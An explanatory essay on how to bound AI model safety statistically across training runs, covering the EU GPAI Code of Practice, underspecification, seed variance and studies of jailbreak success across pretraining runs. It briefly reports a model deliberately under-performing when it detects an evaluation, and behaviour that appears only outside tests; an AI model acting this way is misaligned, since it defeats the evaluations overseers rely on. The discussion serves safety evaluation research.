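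Regulators have also had to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In assessments of large-scale risks under the code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used versions and the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. It means a single version when a company compares two models. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and again under certain later conditions, as well as lighter tests at chosen points throughout development and use.

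### Behavior that direct tests miss

A tester who has the weights may still be unable to observe the behavior of interest. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million ordinary requests, and users send a billion requests a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. The counting argument that required 29 specimens for a limit of one tenth of a population requires about 30 million requests for a limit of one in ten million. None of the answers can be dangerous, and someone has to score them all.

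Rarity alone is not a good reason to train more models, though. If the behavior is equally rare in every model from the recipe, sending more requests to the released model is cheaper than training others. If it is common in some models and absent in others, an ordinary test of the released model will probably show whether it has the behavior. Other models from the recipe are much more informative when the public already uses them, because a year of real use can include far more requests than any test, including many that no tester would have thought of.

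A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The Commission's code includes this in its definition of deception, and gives the example of a model that deliberately under-performs when it detects an evaluation. If a model behaves this way, the test prompts don't represent the prompts in use, and adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

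A defender can fairly reply that the problem is with the prompts, not the number of training runs, because another model from the same recipe might also detect the test. On this view, developers should make tests more realistic and monitor the model after release. Under the code, developers should do both and document how the test environment differs from the real world.

But better tests may not exist when the developer has to decide whether to release the model. In that case, evidence about how the model behaves outside tests must come from elsewhere, such as the record of earlier models trained in a similar way. If one in ten of those models had behaved badly only outside tests, a clean test result for the new model would be much less reassuring.

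The code lets companies apply some evidence about one model to another. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and no known difference between the two should materially increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

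This reasoning probably works better for dangerous abilities than for dangerous tendencies. A model with lower scores in biology is less likely to be able to help someone make a weapon, but two models with equal scores can behave differently in situations the benchmark doesn't cover (a problem called underspecification).

### One batch for a whole fleet

Suppose a factory makes one enormous batch of composite, and an aircraft company cuts the parts for all 1,000 of its airplanes from it. Engineers test specimens from all over the batch and calculate a B-basis value. A limit based on the variation within this batch is the right one for these airplanes, because the factory will never make another batch, even though another might have been weaker.

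Now suppose that one batch in 100 contains a flaw that the strength tests can't reveal, such as a resin that becomes brittle after ten years. If each airplane came from its own batch, about ten of the 1,000 would have the flaw, usually between 4 and 16. If the whole fleet came from one batch, there would be a 99% chance that no airplane had the flaw and a 1% chance that they all did. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 3 airplanes with separate batches and about 100 with a single batch. Adding airplanes from the same batch would not average out the flaw.

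Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, like airplanes from one batch. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer from one copy will probably work on the others, so an attacker has to discover it only once. The shared flaws also have an advantage, because once a tester finds a flaw in one copy, the developer can correct or withdraw all of them together.

The defender can correctly point out that brittleness is a property of this batch, so testing artificially aged specimens would settle the question, while strength tests on other batches would not. But the engineers could only have learned the one-in-100 figure from other batches, and without an aging test it is the best figure they have. A limit on the strength of individual parts also does not account for the chance that the whole fleet fails at once. That chance matters a great deal when deciding whether every hospital in a country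 should use the same model.

Using several separately trained models would spread the risk, but maybe not by much. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability that two independently written programs both fail on the same input is

$$\int \theta(x)^2\,dQ = p^2 + \sigma_\theta^2,$$

where $p$ is the average failure probability and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of $\theta(x)$ across inputs. If all inputs were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and the failures would be independent. Otherwise the programs tend to fail together on the difficult inputs.

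In an invented example, a training recipe produces models that fail only on a certain 2% of prompts. Half of the models fail on each of those prompts, so the average failure probability is 1%. For simplicity, each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

| Two models | Chance that both fail on a random prompt |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of one model | 1% |
| Separate training runs of one recipe | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% |
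| Models that fail independently | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% |

A second training run halves the chance of a joint failure, but that chance is still 50 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent. The remaining problem comes from the recipe, so new seeds won't remove it. Littlewood and Miller show that developing software versions by different methods makes them less likely to fail together. For AI, this suggests using models from different recipes instead of several runs of one recipe.

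### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these populations the reference class problem. A person or thing belongs to many classes at once, and an outcome can have a different frequency in each. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. None of these rates is simply "the" probability that this person will die within the year.

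Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for the other main interpretations of probability, not only for the one that defines it as frequency. His solution is to treat conditional probability as fundamental, so that a probability is always the probability of something given a condition.

A released model belongs to a class that contains only itself, the class of models from its recipe, and the class of all models from its developer. The probability that it will behave dangerously can depend on which class is used to calculate it, so a developer who reports a bound also has to specify which conditions the calculation held fixed.

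A common rule, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For ordinary behavior, this supports testing only the deployed model, since testers can collect thousands of its answers. For behavior that the tests can't reveal, there are no reliable statistics about that model, so the rule supports using a wider class.

Statisticians can also combine two classes. If the mean of the recipe and both variances are known, and run averages follow a normal curve, the best estimate of one model's true average is a weighted mean of its own scores and the recipe's mean. The weight on the model's own average of $J$ scores is

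$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/J}.$$

With the variances from the refusal example, the weight on the model's own scores is 0.6 after one score, 0.9 after six and 0.99 after 100. If the model's scores average 96 and the recipe's mean is 94, the estimate is 95.2 after one score and 95.8 after six, so other training runs quickly stop having much effect on it. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) similarly uses results from repeated cross-validation to help refine the estimate for one particular model.

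However, $J$ is effectively zero for behavior that no test can trigger, no matter how many ordinary prompts the tester has used. The model's own scores then get zero weight, and the estimate is the recipe's mean. So the disagreement about which population to use is largely about how much of the relevant behavior the tests can trigger.

Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A regulator with records on hundreds of models could check whether its predictions were accurate across different groups of models, but a developer with only one model could not.

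### Which population each claim needs

The same company might make any of the following claims, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Population |
|---|---|
| The released model gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of requests | Prompts in use and sampled answers, with the weights fixed |
| Models that customers fine-tune from it will remain safe | Derivatives of the released weights, and the prompts their users send |
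| A new post-training method makes models safer | Post-training runs, from several pretrained models if the claim extends beyond one |
| Another model from this recipe would pass the safety test | Full training runs |
| The company's next model, from a changed recipe, will be safe | Future recipes, which past ones represent only if experts judge them similar |
| The released model has no dangerous behavior that appears only outside tests | Answers in real use, with the record of similar models as indirect evidence before release |

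## Why one training recipe can yield different behavior

The refusal example assumed that runs of one recipe differ, even though they all use the same data, code and settings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that the training data can leave important behavior undetermined, and that arbitrary choices such as the random seed then settle it.

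### Underspecification

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a random part of the examples that they set aside before training. These examples come from the same source as the training examples (the training distribution), so the model's error on them estimates its error on more data from that source. D'Amour and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models with nearly equal held-out error. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because developers can't use held-out error to choose between them.

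A system of equations with more unknowns than equations also has many solutions. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days $D$ for which that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. If they grow by about 10% a day, the early data supply one equation,

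$$\beta - \frac{1}{D} = 0.1,$$

and infinitely many pairs solve it. Two of them are $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$, and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. Both fit the early case counts equally well, including any that the forecaster held out. But with the first pair, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only 1.5%. The fitting procedure starts from a guess and adjusts it until it matches the data, so the guess determines which pair comes out. More early data would only repeat the same equation.

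A neural network often has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the data, and a tiny difference between runs can decide which one each run reaches. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same seed but multiplied one starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds.

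A developer doesn't have to vary every source of chance to see most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for small language models trained five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

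### Structural failure

Sometimes every run has the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so a model that used the ink scored better on held-out photographs than one that ignored it. Every run would therefore tend to produce a model that relies on the ink, which is absent from photographs taken before a doctor has judged the lesion.

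In the notation of the refusal example, a structural failure lowers the recipe's mean $\mu$ on the new data, while underspecification raises the between-run variance $\sigma_b^2$. Training more models helps measure the variance. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a recipe is safe, because the models may all share a defect that appears only when someone tests them on the right data.

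### Stress tests and what they found

A stress test uses inputs chosen to check behavior that the held-out score doesn't measure. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- **Stratified tests** compare scores for different groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- **Shifted tests** use data that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as pixelated photographs.
- **Contrastive tests** change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman", and compare the outputs.

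In each experiment, they train a model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the seed. They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, then compare the stress-test scores. A large spread is evidence of underspecification, but a small spread is weaker evidence against it, because a few seeds produce only some of the models the recipe could return.

| Model | Runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
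|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 full training runs | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.11 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 fine-tunings of one pretrained model | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.09 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, rating how similar two sentences are | 20 fine-tunings of each of 5 pretrained models | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
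| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 20 fine-tunings of each of 5 pretrained models | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

For the image classifiers, a run's score on unaltered images did not reliably predict how well it would do on altered ones. The spread in scores across runs also depended on the alteration. For ResNet-50, it was 0.3 points on brightened images, about an eighth of the spread on pixelated ones.

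The gender test for BERT checked whether the model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". D'Amour and colleagues repeated this for many jobs and compared the results with US employment statistics. A high correlation means the model relies on the link between gender and occupation. Some models relied on it far more than others, although all of them did the ordinary task about equally well.

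Because this experiment repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning, it can separate the variance each contributes. For the gender correlation in the similarity task, the ratio of the between-pretraining mean square to the within-pretraining mean square was 9.66. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained model, the variance between pretraining runs is (9.66 − 1)/20, or 0.43 times the variance within them, which makes it about 30% of the total. A developer who repeated only the fine-tuning would have missed the variance between pretraining runs. Five pretraining runs give only a rough estimate, and later studies, such as *PolyPythias* (2025), repeated language model pretraining many more times.

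The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model for detecting diabetic eye disease ten times and tested it on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Scores varied more on these images than on the ordinary test. However, the new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, and scores vary more on a smaller set even if the models are equally good. Two of the models assigned similarly accurate probabilities on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera, which is more convincing evidence. For ten models that classified skin conditions, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain in only one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), and that result could be luck.

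Reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, can also behave differently when trained with the same recipe. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tunings from each of five pretraining runs. The models' held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. The disagreement grew as a language model was trained against one of the reward models.

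In the same experiments, language models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Combining several reward models didn't prevent this, because they all made similar mistakes.

### Why a variance from ordinary tests cannot be reused

Suppose a developer knows that ResNet-50 averages 19.7% on pixelated images but has measured the standard deviation between runs only on ordinary images, where it is 0.11 points. The B-basis multiplier for 50 runs is 1.646, so the developer would calculate a lower limit of 19.7 − 1.646 × 0.11, or 19.5%. The standard deviation on pixelated images is 2.4 points, which gives a limit of 15.7%. If run averages follow a normal curve, about 47% of new runs would score below 19.5%, rather than the 10% or less that a B-basis limit is meant to allow.

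A single run's held-out accuracy doesn't bound how another run will behave outside the training distribution. Runs that pass a pooling test on ordinary scores may also still differ on a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual checkpoint, and that claims about a learning algorithm require results from several seeds.

### Jordan's reply

Even on ordinary tests, models trained with some random seeds score higher than models trained with others, and developers sometimes train several models and keep the best. In a paper first released as *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan argues that most of this variation comes from which examples happen to be in the test.

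Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. Accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

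Different training runs make about the same number of errors over many images, but on different images, because a network's errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would classify both correctly. The actual figure was 21.83%.

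This gives a way to estimate the real between-run variance. If $V$ is the variance of the test score across runs, $n$ the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum is the variance that independent errors would produce, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the observed 0.149. The remaining variance corresponds to a real between-run standard deviation of about 0.033 points. In the crossed design described earlier, most of the apparent difference between runs would belong to the run-by-prompt term, which shrinks as the tester adds prompts. A follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), used 10,000 runs per setting and again found that the real variance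 was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores.

Jordan's result is compatible with underspecification, which assumes that runs have nearly equal held-out error. Jordan also found that runs differed more on shifted data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the real between-run standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.18 to 0.26 points on three sets of unusual images, such as sketches.

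Independent errors also cannot explain the strongest result from D'Amour and colleagues. The pixelated test has 50,000 images, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, far below the observed 2.4.

Jordan reports another exception, this one on an ordinary test. In 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger version of BERT, the real standard deviation between runs was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. So this variation is not always negligible, even on ordinary data, and a developer has to measure it for each recipe.

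Two networks with equal average accuracy can still fail on different inputs, so small variation in that average is harmless only if nothing else matters. The difference is important if one network fails on a request for help with a weapon and the other does not.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six random seeds. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words the model got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest.

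They also checked whether a small test set could explain such differences. For accents, they compared error rates for the worst-served and best-served groups. Expanding the test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings cut the margin of error for one model to one-ninth, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so the differences between these models were real.

With the original training data, the seed affected fairness measures more than a deliberate design change did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With about twice as much speech, including more varied recordings, the seed had the larger effect in only 6 of 30. Varied data can rule out some of the models that would otherwise fit the training data equally well, which may also explain an older exception. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark whose training data come from several sources, found average standard deviations of 2.6 points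 on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data, a much smaller gap.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports results from 25 training runs of an image generator. On an ordinary quality measure, the standard deviation was 0.438 between models and 0.137 between sets of images from one model, so the between-run share of the variance, $r$, was about 0.91. A large $r$ does not necessarily mean that the runs differ by much, since the spread between models was only about 1.3% of the average score.

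Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) added between-seed variance to comparisons of medical imaging methods in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, a claimed improvement of about 1 point was likely to be false, whatever the size of the test set. But their estimates of seed variation came from tests with only 16 to 188 cases, so the estimates probably include much of the test-set noise that Jordan describes. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller in large tests.

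The most awkward result for tolerance limits is that models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can score at opposite extremes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the larger models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

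A small sample can miss the failures, as with the rare bad run described earlier. If 20% of the recipe's runs scored 0% and the rest scored 100%, the recipe's tenth percentile would be 0%. But there would be a 33% chance that five sampled runs all scored 100%, and the B-basis formula would then return a limit of 100%.

Scores don't always split this way. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomized the last layers of two pretrained language models, then trained the models further. With the same training data, scores on a multiple-choice exam formed two clusters for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

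### Sets of possible models without probabilities

Research on predictive multiplicity asks how much the models that fit a problem about equally well can disagree. The set of such models is called a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it as every model whose error is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$ above that of a baseline model $h_0$:

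$$S_\epsilon(h_0) = \{h : \text{error}(h) \le \text{error}(h_0) + \epsilon\}.$$

Discrepancy and ambiguity are two measures of disagreement between models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. With a tolerance of 1%, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44% in a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

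Both measures are maximums over the set, so they support worst-case claims, such as that no model within the tolerance would change more than a certain share of decisions in that dataset. But the set doesn't include how likely training is to produce each model, which might be half the time or never. So it can't show what 90% of training runs would do, which a B-basis value requires.

Marx and colleagues could calculate exact maximums because they studied simple linear models. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) notes that finding every member of the set is infeasible for neural networks. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes a common substitute, which is to train many models with different seeds, settings or samples of the data and keep the accurate ones.

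If training runs differ only in a randomly chosen seed, the models that pass the accuracy check are a random sample of all the passing models the recipe could produce. With 29 such models, we can be 95% confident that at least 90% of that population would score at or above the sample's lowest stress-test score, even if the scores fall into two clusters. Some models in the population may still score lower. If the developer also chose different settings by hand, the frequencies in the sample reflect those choices, and a percentile calculated from them wouldn't describe any one recipe.

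## How much language models differ between training runs

If we treat each training run as a batch, a bound on a training recipe depends on how much the recipe's runs differ. Researchers have measured this for small language models by pretraining them many times. For larger models, they have mostly repeated only the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from the same pretrained model.

### Early suites of repeated pretraining runs

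For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. They wanted to separate claims about one trained model, which they call an artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it. From each of the 25 models they trained five programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was about the same across pretraining runs, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points. But the correlation across jobs between a program's gender bias and the share of women ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. D'Amour and colleagues had found a narrower range on a similar test with only five pretrained models.

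The same experiments show how the choice of population can change a conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the bias using sentences with swapped pronouns, either adding them at the end of pretraining or using them throughout. Using them throughout gave a lower average correlation, 0.19 against 0.26. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly drew random samples, with replacement, from both the pretraining runs and the 60 jobs in the test, and recalculated the difference each time. The p-value was 0.132. When they kept the 60 jobs fixed and redrew only the runs, it fell to 0.005. The evidence that using the sentences throughout reduces the bias more is therefore strong for those 60 jobs but weak for jobs in general.

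*PolyPythias* covers models that generate text, with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across runs, but individual answers varied. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, two runs would choose the same option on about five questions in eight.

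In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, prediction error jumped during training and final accuracy was low. A bell curve fitted to five similar averages would miss rare bad runs like these. Statistics on the two runs' weights began to look unusual long before their test scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so a developer could not have used this method to stop a bad run early.

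These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may differ less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained models gave to the next token. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

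### Refusals in 150 models

None of these suites included models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models fail on the same prompts when they come from different pretraining runs. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. At 1 billion parameters, it has three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, which are ways of choosing and filtering the training text. The researchers post-trained each of these 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. The post-training used example conversations, some about safety, and then pairs of better and worse answers.

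Every model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Jailbreak prompts are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. A separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, which gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. The correlation between two models' rates measures how far the same prompts got past both.

Twenty answers give a rough estimate of a rate, so a model tested twice would not correlate perfectly with itself. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's self-correlation from two halves of its answers, adjusted to the full 20. They then divided the correlation between two models by the geometric mean of their self-correlations. For one data recipe, models built on the same pretrained model had an average correlation of 0.930 with each other and self-correlations of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation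 was 0.984 (0.930/0.945).

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Second model's non-refusal rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first's | Prompts with a non-refusal rate of at least 90% in the first model that also reach 90% in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
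| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only a further 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 data recipes.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and on the prompts where one model did worst, a model from another run on the same data did only about 7% better. Much of this agreement comes from requests and jailbreaks that get past nearly every model. The researchers took 1,212 prompts that combined a fixed set of requests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, and subtracted the average effect of each request and each jailbreak. The drop in correlation from a new pretraining run then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, which suggests that the runs differ mainly in which combinations they fail on.

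A tester looking for a model's worst weakness may find a different one after the model is pretrained again on the same data. Two models had the same most successful jailbreak in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data. Failure patterns were also distinctive enough to match the first and second post-trainings of all 75 pretrained models. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matching was correct 98% of the time.

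### Why the average gives a different answer

The data recipe mattered much more for how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

These results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on either model's average failure rate. Suppose one model fails to refuse three prompts 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and another fails 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Their correlation is exactly 1, although the second fails 20 percentage points more often on each prompt. A third model with rates of 60%, 40% and 20% has the same average as the first, but its correlation with the first is −1.

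In the crossed design described earlier, the variance table reflects the run term, and the correlation mostly reflects the run-by-prompt term. A change in the data seems to make a model more or less willing to refuse across many prompts, which shifts the average. A new pretraining run also makes some prompts more likely to succeed and others less, but over thousands of prompts these changes largely cancel in the average.

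The contrast is clearest in post-training, where the seed changed how often a model refused but hardly changed which prompts were difficult for it. In a separate check on another 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers changed only the seed of the last post-training stage. The largest difference in refusal rate between models ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 points across seven sets of prompts, while the corrected correlation between models stayed between 0.981 and 0.989.

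With the data fixed, pretraining accounts for 32/(32 + 19), or about 63%, of the variance in the average rate. It also accounts for nearly all of the variation in which prompts succeed. A developer who repeats only the post-training would therefore miss most of the variation between runs of the same recipe.

### Repeating a seed does not repeat the run

Each new pretraining run in that experiment also had a new seed, so the seed might have caused the differences. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The reruns had bit-for-bit identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. After the same post-training, models from the three runs had an average corrected correlation of 0.844. That is slightly above the 0.814 for runs of this data recipe with different seeds, and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining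 run.

The remaining cause is small rounding differences from processors working in parallel. In a test with three runs from one seed, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed after the first training step, by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the distance between the first full rerun and the original was 86% of the distance between two runs with different seeds, and by the end it was 94%. Jordan's image classifiers behaved similarly when one starting weight changed by 0.1%.

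The researchers also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for comparable pairs that shared neither. Moving the training to different hardware and software also had no detectable effect. The two reruns were only 0.011 closer to each other than the first rerun was to the original, and the interval for that difference included zero.

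Even the small advantage of sharing a seed may not hold in general. On harmless prompts, models from runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.819, below the 0.851 for runs with different seeds. All of these comparisons come from a handful of runs on one data recipe.

Prediction error would not have revealed any of this, because both reruns stayed within about 0.011 of the original runs' average error for nearly all of training. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight pretraining runs of small models with their original seeds, and the error changed by at most 0.0029. It concludes that the results are repeatable, which is reasonable for the average error, but two models can have the same error and still fail on different prompts.

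Each training run is a batch, and its seed number identifies only some of the settings it started from. Other people can use a published seed to recreate the model only if they can also reproduce every rounding error. The result would then be an exact copy, which adds no evidence about the recipe.

Post-training is much more reproducible. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models a second time with the same seeds but divided the work among the processors differently. The corrected correlation between the first and second versions was 0.9999, and no model's refusal rate on any of the seven prompt sets changed by more than 2.3 percentage points. This is probably because post-training makes only small changes to weights that already determine most of the model's behavior.

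### Judging a recipe by one model

One model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from the average for its data recipe by 3.44 points. The averages of the 25 recipes varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order to their six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

With three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, the error falls to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. Post-training one pretrained model three times would reduce the error much less. If pretraining accounts for 63% of the variance, the error would fall only to about 3.0 points, and repeating the post-training more times would not bring it below about 2.7.

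A limit for the next model needs a wider margin than an estimate of the average. Suppose a developer trains three models from scratch, measures each one's average refusal rate on the same prompts, and finds a standard deviation of 3.44 points. The B-basis multiplier for three measurements is 6.155, so the lower limit for a new model's average would be 21 points below the mean of the three. Most of that margin comes from having only three runs to estimate the spread. If many similar recipes had shown the same spread, the developer could treat 3.44 as known. The multiplier would then be 1.282 + 1.645/√3 = 2.23, and the margin would be 7.7 points. The 25 data recipes are useful evidence for such a figure, at least for models of this size and kind.

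The judge is a weakness of the study because it often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which the researchers lowered to 27.8% after people checked a sample of its labels. Because models that share a pretraining run give similar answers, the judge could make the same mistakes on them and exaggerate their agreement. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Using their labels, sharing a pretraining run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's. The interval for the 0.156 figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

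The models are also small. The researchers tested only one data recipe at three sizes, and a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the effect shrinks as models grow. Replacing the safety examples with a different public set made almost no difference, but the post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

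### Fine-tuning seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, that share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

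Random sampling of answers explains part of that 9-point gap. With 440 requests, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five equally harmful models would typically span less than 5 points. The gap is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so it exaggerates the usual effect of the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so the main finding did not depend on the seed.

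Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar mixture in a much larger model. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the letters in the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
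| Typical length of the reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 |

The 7.7-point range in test scores was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or training method. Part of the range probably comes from formatting, because the lowest-scoring run also omitted the final line most often. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval was wide, from 2.3 to 27.7.

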